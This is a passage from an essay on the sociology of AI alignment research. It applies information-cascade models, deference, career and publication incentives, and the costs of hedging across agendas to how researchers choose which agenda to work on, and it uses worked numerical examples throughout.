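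Researchers who work on agenda B for the field's sake, but think agenda A is more likely to succeed, can therefore defend B in seminars without being insincere. People can also work on an agenda without being committed to it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022) distinguishes deferring to people because they know better from deferring because one is expected to go along with them. A fellow who takes on a mentor's project may be deferring only for the second reason.

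A newcomer who can endorse either agenda still has to decide which probability to use when choosing between them. Suppose 80 people work on agenda A and 20 on agenda B. The newcomer's impression gives B a 2% chance of being right, while their all-things-considered belief gives it 20%. Using the impression, they would add 0.036 percentage points by joining B and 0.045 by joining A, so they should join A. Using the all-things-considered belief, they would add 0.36 points by joining B and should do that instead.

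The all-things-considered belief is better for estimating how many people an agenda needs, since it uses more of the evidence. Impressions are more useful for deciding who those people should be. If B needs more researchers, the natural volunteers are people who still find it convincing, because they understand the case for it and will probably work harder. The newcomer in the example would be a poor candidate if someone like that were available. But people who find B convincing may be slow to notice that it is failing, so they need outside opinions more when deciding whether to continue than when choosing their next experiment.

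Endorsement also makes honest reporting harder, because the number of people who argue for an agenda becomes as poor a guide to what they believe as the number who work on it. Aird's advice to say which kind of belief one is reporting would therefore have to cover endorsement too. This matters most when someone has to rely on a method rather than just study it. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how likely its safeguards are to work, and advocates' commitment to those safeguards is poor evidence of that.

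## When does deference make a whole field converge?

A newcomer to alignment can't ask every experienced researcher for an honest opinion, but can easily see what they work on. Copying those choices is often sensible, but if everyone does it, a few early choices can set the direction of the whole field. Economists call this an *information cascade*, in which people copy earlier choices and so never reveal their own evidence. People in a cascade see only what others chose, whereas the scientists in the bandit model saw one another's results and could give up on an approach because of them.

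### How two researchers can decide for everyone

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels the first person's tip for A, which leaves only the 51%, so the second person also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from that choice and reasons the same way. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee suggests that researchers who pick a "hot" topic may be doing something similar.

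*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes a simpler version that is easy to apply to research. Suppose one of two agendas, A and B, is better, and nobody has an initial reason to favor either. Researchers choose in turn. Each has private evidence that points to the better agenda 70% of the time, sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and follows their own evidence when the two agendas look equally good.

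The first researcher follows their own evidence. So does the second, because evidence that contradicts the first choice only produces a tie. Now suppose both chose A. The third researcher can work out that two pieces of evidence favor A, each of which multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Even if the third researcher's own evidence favors B, the odds on A are

(7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3,

which is a probability of 70%. The third researcher therefore joins A whatever their own evidence, and the choice tells the fourth researcher nothing. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, as is everyone after that.

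If the first two disagree, their choices cancel and the third starts afresh. Each pair has a 0.49 chance of agreeing on the better agenda, a 0.09 chance of agreeing on the worse one, and a 0.42 chance of splitting. The probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09/0.58,

or about 16%. It stays at 16% however many people follow. The table compares this with a field in which each researcher can see all the earlier evidence and goes with the majority.

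| Researcher's place in line | Right if only earlier choices are visible | Right if earlier evidence is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 70% |
| 3rd | 78% | 78% |
| 5th | 82% | 84% |
| 7th | 83% | 87% |
| 11th | 84% | 92% |
| 25th | 84% | 98% |

Seven people who pool their evidence do better than a thousand who watch each other's choices. If the evidence is weaker, and right only 60% of the time, the cascade goes wrong in 31% of cases, while 101 people who pooled such evidence would be wrong about 2% of the time. But pooling works this well only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and alignment researchers mostly read the same papers.

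A cascade can also leave nobody working on the better agenda. In the 70% example, there is a 9% chance that the first two researchers both choose the worse agenda and everyone after them follows. If ten researchers chose independently, the chance that all of them would miss the better agenda is about six in a million. Even a correct cascade spreads effort poorly, since it puts nearly everyone on one agenda when the evidence gives only an 84% chance that it is the better one.

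If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed, the chance of a wrong cascade is 25%, compared with 16% if they follow their own evidence. With a coin toss, the second researcher sometimes matches the first by luck, and the third can't tell whether the match was luck or evidence. A field therefore benefits from people who back their own evidence in close cases, even if they do so out of overconfidence.

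### One expert who looks like ten

The researchers in this model don't overestimate the evidence a cascade provides. They are 84% confident in the chosen agenda and right 84% of the time. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, point out that perfectly rational people can't often be both very confident and wrong, and examine what happens when people forget that those they copy were copying too.

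People who treat copied opinions as independent will double count evidence, as the newcomer did with one researcher's odds and two copies of them. If ten people favor agenda A only because one expert does, and the expert's evidence is right 70% of the time, treating their ten opinions as independent puts the odds on A at (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, instead of 7 to 3. The error can grow quickly when people build on each other's stated beliefs. In Eyster and Rabin's account, the third person in line counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times, and the number keeps doubling, so the tenth counts it 256 times.

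Partial deference has the same effect, but milder. If ten people's estimates are equally noisy and any two have a correlation of 0.5, their average is as accurate as the average of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent estimates. Adding more such people never makes it more accurate than the average of two independent estimates.

It would help if researchers stated their confidence as well as their choice. In the cascade above, the third researcher joins A in either case, but is 93% confident if their own evidence favors A and only 70% confident if it favors B, so anyone who hears the number can recover the evidence. But this works only if listeners account for the influence of earlier opinions on later ones. Eyster and Rabin simulated a setting in which everyone's exact beliefs were visible and rational people would always find the truth eventually. Naive people, who ignored this influence,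 became certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

### What breaks a cascade

The basic model assumes that the value of joining an agenda doesn't depend on how many people already work on it. Researchers who care about marginal value will turn away from a crowded agenda even if they think it is the better one. Suppose that, as in the earlier two-agenda example, each additional person removes about 5% of an agenda's remaining chance of failure. Suppose also that a cascade on A has begun and the next researcher's own evidence favors B, which leaves their odds on A at 7/3. They will still join A if it has only a few more people than B. Once it has 17 more, they contribute more by joining B.

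A researcher whose evidence favors A would keep joining A until its lead reached 51, so at a lead of 17 choices start to reveal evidence again. If the next person joins B, everyone learns that their evidence favored B. If the next person joins A, confidence in A rises and copying resumes until the lead reaches 34. Because researchers periodically learn from each other's choices, an early mistake is no longer permanent.

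*Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti et al., 2014) shows that crowding has this effect under fairly general conditions. In one example, each person's private evidence is right two-thirds of the time. Without crowding, people's shared confidence in an option can never rise above 80%. If people dislike crowding just enough to choose the worse option when ten fewer people before them have chosen it, shared confidence eventually settles above 96% or below 4%. With a weaker dislike of crowding, people become even more certain, but it takes longer. The benefit isn't guaranteed, because people may start alternating between the options purely to avoid the crowd, and then others again learn nothing from their choices.

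Crowding can even encourage copying. Someone who joins an agenda despite the crowd presumably has strong evidence for it, so others may give that choice extra weight. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) finds that this effect can outweigh a moderate disadvantage of crowding. A well-known researcher who moves to an already popular agenda might influence newcomers in this way.

New results can also end a cascade. If a public experiment favors B and is as reliable as one researcher's private evidence, the odds on A fall from 49/9 to 7/3. The next researcher whose evidence favors B then faces a tie and follows their own evidence. This happens even if a thousand people have already joined A, because the cascade never contained more than two people's worth of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when evidence is right 75% of the time, a thousand people end up in the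 correct cascade 81% of the time with no public news, 86% with an average of one public result, and 98% with an average of ten.

They also give a real case of a sudden reversal. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. Researchers can't switch as easily as farmers who buy new seed every year, so a new result will probably redirect newcomers first. But even newcomers may not change direction if they double count. A newcomer who thinks the odds on A are 4,800 to 1 will still think they are about 2,000 to 1 after the same experiment.

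### What a follower gains and loses

Individuals usually do better by following others. In the 70% example, a researcher who ignores everyone is right 70% of the time, while a late follower is right 84% of the time. The follower also saves effort, since reaching an informed view of a single agenda can take as long as a doctorate. A newcomer can instead pick someone with good judgment, work on that person's agenda, and learn from the work whether the reasons for it hold up. Large projects also need some deference, because twenty people can't run an experiment together if each follows a different plan.

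Deference makes a field converge when newcomers defer to the same people. Suppose there are ten equally good mentors, each with a different agenda. If newcomers choose mentors at random, each agenda gets about a tenth of them. If newcomers instead choose in proportion to how many followers each mentor already has, and each mentor starts with one, the largest agenda gets 29% of the newcomers on average and the smallest gets 1%. If everyone chooses the most popular mentor, the other nine agendas get nobody. The newcomers defer to their mentors equally in all three cases.

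*Dangers of deference*, a 2022 post, warns about this habit of deferring to people because others do. It also lists costs to the follower. A borrowed opinion is hard to apply, as xccf argued. It is also hard to revise when new evidence arrives, because it comes without the details that produced it. Someone who expects to defer anyway has less reason to look for evidence, and so learns less.

Followers can also misread the people they follow. The post describes people who infer a belief from someone's behavior, or mistake a position adopted for public relations for a sincere one. This can easily happen in alignment, since a senior researcher may have chosen an agenda because it suited them or was neglected, not because it seemed the most promising. Instructions also get distorted when they pass through several people. If each person in a chain correctly passes on 90% of what matters, the sixth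 person gets only 59% of what the first one meant, and the first person may have changed their mind by then.

One commenter on the post replied that relying on others makes people much more efficient, and probably more often correct, as long as they rely on mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. This is reasonable advice for choosing a medicine, but in alignment it is less clear who counts as mainstream, and if all newcomers followed the mainstream, nobody would be left to test the alternatives.

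### Do alignment researchers follow a few leaders?

A leader who is only slightly better informed than others can make a whole field converge. Suppose the first researcher's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The second researcher and everyone after defer to the first. The whole field is then right 71% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if all were equally well informed. Followers gain from deferring only if the leader is right more than 84% of the time. That is hard to establish in alignment, where nobody has much of a track record.

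Some researchers think the field has this problem. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Four of them said that many people in the field don't think enough for themselves, and that some are too willing to adopt the views of a small elite such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realizing it. Another, Daniel Filan, complained that people look for the "community-approved way" of doing things.

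McLean did not choose a representative sample, and the other 13 may not have raised the subject. The experts also disagreed a good deal. For instance, seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. But McLean had asked them to avoid deferring in their answers, and people with varied impressions can still make similar choices, so this disagreement doesn't show that they act independently.

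More recent evidence is mixed. Fellowships still steer many newcomers toward a few mentors' projects, and in 2025 Benson-Tilsen described following Yudkowsky into decision theory. But the field did not simply follow Google DeepMind's team away from sparse autoencoders that year.

A crowded agenda is not itself evidence of a cascade, since researchers with good independent evidence would also agree. Stronger evidence would be groups with little contact settling on different agendas. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite this kind of evidence from medicine. In England in 1938, surgeons in some regions removed children's tonsils at half the national rate and surgeons in others at three times that rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation.

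### Who should defer less

Another commenter on *Dangers of deference* proposed that the right amount of deference depends on a person's role. People who hope to make new discoveries should be especially reluctant to defer on the topics they specialize in. They can still defer about what is worth investigating. If someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should look into what that person investigated and judge it for themselves.

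The same reasoning leads to different advice for people in other roles. A grantmaker, or a developer deciding whether a system is safe to release, needs the most accurate belief available and so should draw on everyone's judgment. Someone whose forecasts many others rely on should report their own impression separately, in Aird's sense, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice. One person may have several of these roles in the same week.

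In the 70% example, explorers ignore the crowd and are right less often than researchers who follow it. But if one in ten researchers is an explorer, and the others know which ones are, the explorers' choices keep adding evidence that everyone else can use. If the crowd has chosen the worse agenda, about 70% of the explorers will be working on the better one.

Banerjee noted that people who didn't yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In a field of 600, roughly the size of technical AI safety in 2025, an average of 506 people would choose the better agenda if everyone saw the choices made before theirs. If the first 25 chose without seeing anyone else's choice and the rest then saw all 25 choices, the average would be at least 580.

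Nobody can keep the first 25 people in a real field from seeing one another's choices, but smaller groups can have junior members give their views before senior ones. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, mention that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts still do. A laboratory could ask junior researchers to write down their views of an agenda before the director speaks.

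Separate communities would also help. If five groups chose without watching each other and each fell into its own cascade, most of the groups would choose the better agenda 97% of the time, and all five would miss it only about once in 11,000 cases. The groups could still share every experimental result, as long as they didn't share opinions about which agenda to join until each group had chosen.

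## How do careers and publication pull researchers toward popular agendas?

Researchers can crowd onto one agenda without copying anyone's opinion if the same kind of work gets all of them published, hired and funded. Groups that never watched each other would still tend to make similar choices, because they would face the same employers.

In Kitcher's model, competition for credit spreads researchers out, because each person on a crowded agenda has a smaller chance at the prize. But nobody has yet won a prize for solving alignment, and researchers live on salaries and grants, which they get partly by publishing papers. They can publish about as easily on a crowded agenda as on an empty one. Suppose that in the two-agenda example, a year on A yields two papers and a year on B yields one, however many people work on each. Researchers who want papers will all join A, and the field's chance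 of success will be 49.7%, compared with 62.0% when they compete for shared credit. Crowding may even make A more attractive, because it brings more colleagues, more reviewers who know the topic and more people to cite the work.

### How easy problems win

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most of the field is "streetlighting," like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth, who favors theoretical work, mainly blames selection.

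In his example, Alice and Bob enter the field through a fellowship or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is producing something but can't easily tell whether it will matter.

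Small differences add up quickly under this kind of selection. Suppose 50 people start on an easy agenda and 50 on a hard one, all with six-month grants. In each grant period, 90% of those on the easy agenda and 60% of those on the hard one have results to show, and only they get another grant. After four grants, about 33 people remain on the easy agenda and six on the hard one, even if nobody preferred easy work.

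Wentworth points out that selection favors easy problems whether or not they are the right ones, so his model can't show that the field has gone wrong. He assumes it has and refers readers to other posts for the argument.

### Results that people can judge quickly

A reviewer can check a higher score on a familiar test much faster than a new way of thinking about agents. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Silva's main concern is that safety research ignores racism and other present harms, which is very different from Wentworth's concern. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly. But both critics describe a field where researchers mostly study what they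 can measure on a model.

Over the same years, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6% because almost all the growth happened in other areas. The total number of safety papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to nearly 1,300 in 2025, while the number on agent foundations rose from about six to about eight. These counts leave out work that theorists post on forums. Machine learning conferences also favor measurable results on any subject, so the 94% may reflect where Silva looked as much as what alignment researchers prefer.

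Surveys of the field have a similar bias. Arb Research's survey mostly includes work that people can already write up, so a newcomer who uses it to look for a neglected agenda will mostly find agendas that already produce papers.

### Where the jobs are

In 2025, Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. Even a few percent of these companies' staff is a lot of people in a field of several hundred. Arb listed 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone, including teams for interpretability, control and the character of its models. Judging by their names, none works mainly on agent foundations. A researcher who wants the widest choice of jobs therefore has good reason to learn skills these teams use.

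Wentworth thinks companies also favor convenient theories. He imagines Sam, the head of an AI company, who wants to build advanced AI first and needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two experts, one whose views rule out racing ahead safely and one whose views might allow it. Sam adopts the second expert's views, perhaps sincerely, and the company's researchers then work within them.

This is a story rather than evidence, though even a harsh reviewer of the post agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. But companies also support agendas that aren't optimistic. Arb Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organizations working on AI control, which assumes a hostile model. Control is still convenient for companies because, as with the optimistic agendas, they can pursue it while continuing to build more capable systems.

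Company jobs don't explain everything either. Most of the 2026 safety papers at ICLR and ICML had no traceable link to a known safety organization or funder. Many of their authors were probably responding to the ordinary academic incentive to publish at those conferences, whatever the topic.

### Who trains the newcomers

Mentors tend to reproduce the field's current division of labor even when they aren't trying to. If one agenda has ten times as many mentors as another, its mentors train about ten times as many newcomers, whether or not the agenda needs them.

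Introductory courses can narrow a newcomer's choice of research agenda before they meet a mentor. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* reported that BlueDot, which runs widely used AI safety courses, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three-fifths of the articles in its short course on why alignment is difficult were about training models on human or AI feedback. The commenter was not neutral, having written a rival course, but no other course was recommended as commonly as BlueDot's.

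Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. In his view, these clubs attract typical science students who don't know enough mathematics to see how to approach the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a largely separate community. But according to a reply, only about 20% of MATS fellows over four programs had been undergraduates, and about half of those MATS accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants. That suggests a different cause of uniformity, since people are likely to recommend a program to friends with similar interests.

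Citations may also favor large groups. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses research by Roytburg and Miller, who found that people working to prevent an AI takeover and people working on socially judicious AI tend to cite their own side. If the same is true of smaller divisions within alignment, few people will cite a researcher who joins a tiny agenda, however good the work is.

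### Access to models and computing power

Normally, only a company's own staff can change how its most advanced model is trained, but outsiders can experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, Arb Research noted that Chinese companies often release a model's weights as soon as they finish training it. These releases give outsiders plenty of material for interpretability and steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs), but much less opportunity to study how a leading company's training methods shape its models.

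Access therefore affects which experiments people do, but it doesn't explain why so many of them do experiments. Agent foundations, which is mostly theoretical, needs hardly any computing power. If a shortage of computing power were the main constraint, we would expect researchers outside the companies to move toward theory, but the conference figures show no sign of that.

### Short grants and lonely work

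The six-month grants in the earlier example do much of the damage. If funders checked only once, after two years, and accepted any result from that time, about 49 of the 50 people on the hard agenda would keep their funding, and all 50 on the easy one. (This assumes that a bad six months says nothing about the next six.)

One junior researcher who commented on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that almost everyone at that stage chases papers for too long. A first good paper is worth having because it shows that a person can do research, but after that it may be better to spend time learning. The commenter would have realized this sooner without short grants that required visible progress.

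Benson-Tilsen, who had followed Yudkowsky into decision theory, made a stronger complaint in the same discussion. He feared that a physicist who joined MATS would soon be applying for an extension, writing a grant proposal and wondering which fashionable technique to pick up, instead of thinking about the problem from scratch. Someone involved with MATS replied that good mentors and peers who criticize one's ideas are valuable, but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and hoped to let some of them explore for one or two years.

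Even with longer grants, someone who works on an unusual agenda may be the only person able to judge whether it is going well. A commenter noted that Einstein needed about ten years to go from a first idea to a publishable theory, and another replied that it is hard to decide whom to fund when good work may show no visible progress for years. A third described trying the hard version of the problem several times, alone and without funding, and burning out each time.

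Researchers may join a popular agenda partly because they reasonably fear fooling themselves. The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy has said that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning "without regular contact with reality." A popular agenda provides that contact through experiments that can fail and colleagues who notice mistakes.

Wentworth gives a less flattering explanation. His character Carol glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier before she has really thought about it. She finds a justification only afterwards, for instance that the easier work will help with near-term systems. Wentworth admits he is speculating about other people's thoughts. One commenter doubted that this happens much, because the field respects people who point out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier, researchers would say openly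 that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends.

### What researchers said in 2024

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in the spring of 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave). Respondents were less enthusiastic about other practical methods for current kinds of models, less still about plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and least about theoretical approaches. Yet they generally did not think that research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

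Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer tangible and prestigious progress in the short term. This may be true, but it is their interpretation of the ranking. They disclose that AE Studio wants to pursue neglected approaches, most of which would fall into the unpopular theoretical category. They recruited nearly all the respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum, and offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. The sample included people from many organizations, and 18% said they were helping to lead one, but nobody knows how closely it matched the field.

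The two main findings are compatible. In the two-agenda example, everyone can think A is more likely to succeed and still want more people working on B. The survey results are consistent with a field that has concentrated too heavily on its favorite agendas, but also with one that has too few people to cover everything.

Respondents predicted their colleagues' ranking of the agendas quite accurately. So if they were crowding into the same agendas, it was probably not because they misjudged what others found promising. They did misjudge other opinions. For example, most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. The survey is now more than two years old, and much of the field has joined since.

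### In defense of the streetlight

Easy agendas may be popular because they are good. A critic of Wentworth's post argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability, and another commenter said he had always sympathized with the drunk. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose the keys are in the park with probability 0.8 and under the light with probability 0.2. An hour's search finds them 2% of the time if they are in the park, and 50% of the time if they are under the light. The first hour is worth

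0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% in the park, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% under the light.

Tractability is a good reason for the first people to join an easy agenda, but a much weaker reason for the hundredth. Someone who loses their keys at night should start looking under the streetlight, where searching is easiest. But each hour without success halves the chance that the keys are there and they have missed them, and after three hours they should search the dark park instead.

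Working on the hard problems also has risks. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, so most of them must be wrong, and a determined researcher may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. This commenter guessed that such stubbornness had done as much harm as streetlighting. Another thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real systems. A third thought MIRI had put people off theory, because many took its pessimism to mean that all such work was hopeless. In that case, careers would have little to do with the decline in theoretical work.

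Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the dispute to an older one about language. Many researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding, a view Gao thinks has become hard to defend. He suggested that work on today's models could likewise turn out to be a step toward solving the hard problem. Wentworth replied that the test is whether the work will still be useful once the rest of the problem is solved, and that most popular work won't be. He largely agreed with Gao about interpretability, one of the most popular agendas, which he thought might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

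Gao's example is also a reason not to trust popularity, because the approach that succeeded had been unfashionable. He recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and that hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how performance improves with scale.

### When competition rewards risk

Fear of ending up with nothing to show favors safe work, but competition can push the other way, as it does in Gross and Bergstrom's model. With N researchers and K equal prizes, such as jobs, judges who can see exactly how valuable each result is give the prizes to the K most valuable successes. A researcher whose project succeeds with probability p can therefore expect to win, in prizes,

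p × (the probability that fewer than K rivals succeed with riskier projects).

Two researchers competing for one prize choose unpredictably among projects with a 41% to 100% chance of success, and half of their choices have a chance below 54%. A researcher can win by succeeding at a risky project, or by choosing a safe one while the rival fails. In a large field, the safe approach stops working because enough rivals are almost certain to succeed, so everyone chooses projects with the same chance of success, p = K/N, where K is the number of prizes and N is the number of researchers.

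Established researchers can often opt out of competing for the top places. A bigger prize draws more people in and makes everyone who competes take more risk. In the earlier example, the top quarter of places earned twice the ordinary reward, and half the researchers competed. If those places earn three times the ordinary reward, three-quarters compete, on projects that succeed a third of the time.

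Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests that junior researchers should want more risk than senior ones. They compare ten postdocs competing for three jobs with ten assistant professors competing for nine promotions, and find that the postdocs often choose projects riskier than any the professors would consider. Alignment fellows and their mentors may be in similar positions. Yet the junior researchers who replied to Wentworth complained of pressure to produce low-risk papers.

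The difference may come from the model's assumption that judges can tell how valuable a result is. Gross and Bergstrom note that the incentive to take risks shrinks as judges get worse at this. If judges picked winners at random from all the successful projects, the projects most likely to succeed would also be the most likely to win, and everyone would choose the safest. Alignment looks more like the version with poor judges, because people who hire alignment researchers can tell whether someone finished a paper but have little idea whether it will help to align a much more capable system.

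### Can credit reward mavericks?

Heesen (2019), in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, considers whether credit could produce a good mix of ambitious and cautious scientists. In his model, a scientist chooses a project's probability of success p and its impact c. These choices determine the speed λ, the rate at which the scientist completes such projects. Aiming for higher impact or greater certainty makes the work slower. If credit is proportional to impact, the scientist earns on average

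c × p × λ

per unit of time. Heesen proves that under fairly general assumptions, exactly one combination of p and c gives a scientist the most credit. It depends on how that scientist's abilities trade off against each other. In his example, one scientist does best with a success probability of 0.52 and an impact of 0.38, and another does best with the two numbers reversed.

Credit therefore doesn't push everyone toward safe work. Scientists who are good at ambitious projects get more credit by doing them, so even those who care only about their reputation have reason to choose them. But nothing ensures that the field has the right number of these scientists. Suppose that 30% of scientists are suited to ambitious work and the field would do best with 60%. Extra rewards for high impact would make both cautious and ambitious scientists aim higher, but the share suited to ambitious work would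 still be 30%. When Heesen makes credit proportional to the square of impact, the impact that the cautious scientist chooses rises from 0.38 to 0.53, and the impact that the ambitious one chooses rises from 0.52 to 0.64.

Extra rewards for ambition could also worsen scientists' choice of problems. Strevens argued that credit proportional to impact already gives them the right incentives for that choice. Both ways of giving credit would be difficult to apply in alignment, because scientists' peers would have to recognize which work has impact.

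### Telling merit from incentive

Counting people or papers can't show why an agenda is popular, because the counts could be the same whether researchers chose it on its merits or because they wanted a job. Comparing people who face different incentives is a better test.

Hill and Stein compared proteins in structural biology at the 90th and 10th percentiles of scientific promise, as predicted from what was known before work began. Scientists finished the structures of the promising proteins more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality fell less with promise in federally funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. One would expect this if competition was part of the cause, and not only that promising proteins were harder to study.

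Alignment researchers with secure long-term funding could be a similar comparison group. Merit becomes a more likely explanation if they choose the same agendas as people on six-month grants, and incentives become more likely if they spread out more. The comparison would be imperfect, since many people with secure funding earned it by working on popular agendas. An experiment with random assignment would avoid that problem. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed, and scientists who thought it very competitive planned fewer quality checks. A similar survey could randomly tell alignment researchers that their funding would last six months or five years and then ask them to choose an agenda, though people may not do what they say they would.

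Researchers could test merit more directly by checking which findings from popular and unpopular agendas of 2022 or 2023 still hold on the much more capable models of 2026. Theoretical work would be harder to score this way, and a finding that survived might still fail on later systems.

Data on when researchers leave an agenda would also help. If they usually give up on hard problems when a grant runs out, Wentworth's selection model probably describes them well. If they usually leave after an experiment fails or someone finds a flaw in the approach, the field may be learning that those problems are less promising than they looked.

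## What happens if everyone hedges, and who should commit?

Researchers who worry that a popular agenda will fail can hedge by splitting their week between it and something else, instead of leaving it. If everyone does this, the field can lose a great deal even though the total hours worked stay the same.

Suppose a field has 60 researchers and two agendas, and each agenda needs at least 30 full-time people to make any progress. Thirty specialists on each are just enough. If all 60 people split their time equally instead, a survey would still show the equivalent of 30 full-time people on each agenda. But everyone would now have two literatures to follow and two sets of code to maintain. If that takes a tenth of their time, each agenda gets the work of only 27 full-time people, and neither makes any progress.

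Switching agendas frequently has a similar effect. Suppose it takes a year to learn an agenda well enough to contribute, and everyone switches every two years. Each agenda still has 30 people at all times, but about 15 of them are learning. Over six years, a researcher who stays with one agenda has five productive years, one who switches every two years has three, and one who switches every year has none.

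### Sixty people and four agendas

Suppose there are four agendas, at most one of which is right. Each has a 0.2 chance of being right, which leaves a 0.2 chance that all four are wrong. A correct agenda is certain to succeed if it has the minimum scale of 30 people, and it achieves nothing with fewer.

If 60 researchers spread themselves evenly across four agendas, each agenda gets 15 people and the field's chance of success is zero. If all 60 join one agenda, the chance is 0.2. If they commit to two agendas in groups of 30, the chance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the most that 60 people can achieve.

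Nobody in the evenly spread field has made an obvious mistake, since the four agendas are equally promising. No one can fix the problem alone either, because one person moving leaves one agenda with 16 people and another with 14. Fifteen people would have to move together. The best possible chance also changes abruptly with the size of the field. It is 0.2 with 59 people and 0.8 with 120, when an even spread is ideal.

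All this depends on the minimum being sharp. The table compares it with two more gradual success functions. One is Kitcher's S-shaped function, stretched so that a correct agenda is certain to succeed at 30 people. The other is the function from the two-agenda example, 1 − e^(−n/20), which has diminishing returns from the first person.

| People on each agenda | Sharp minimum of 30 | S-shaped | Diminishing returns throughout |
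|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 20% | 20% | 19.0% |
| 30 / 30 / 0 / 0 | 40% | 40% | 31.1% |
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 0 | 0% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| 15 / 15 / 15 / 15 | 0% | 40% | 42.2% |

Three groups of 20 do best with the S-shaped function, while the even spread does best with diminishing returns throughout. Splitting the week also does less harm when returns diminish throughout. If 60 hedgers each lost a tenth of their time, the field's chance would fall from 42.2% to 39.3%.

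Nobody knows the minimum scale an alignment agenda needs to work, and it surely varies. A mathematician may need only a few people to talk to, while experiments on large models need engineers and computing power. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, which uses fairly simple tools on a model's internals to solve specific safety problems. If the minimum there were 30, the agenda might have twice the people it needs, or one resignation might leave it with too few.

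### Opinions that never improve

Hedging also means that the field learns less. If the 60 researchers all adopt the average opinion, 0.2 for each agenda, and divide their time to match, no agenda gets far enough to succeed or to fail informatively. A year later, the average opinion is therefore still 0.2 for each.

Suppose that one group of 30 works on agenda A and another group of 30 on agenda B, and that a year of this work settles whether each agenda is right. If both turn out to be wrong, everyone can raise their estimate for each of the other two from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or one-third. The field learns this only because some people pursued A and B much further than average opinion justified.

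Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is one example. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs helped to detect properties of text from a model's internal activity. The technique initially looked promising for several purposes, including finding flaws in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In an informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly fooled by good results until they searched for a stronger comparison method and the advantage disappeared. Someone working on SAEs one day a week might well have stopped at the first good result, or never have got that far.

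### Do alignment researchers stack?

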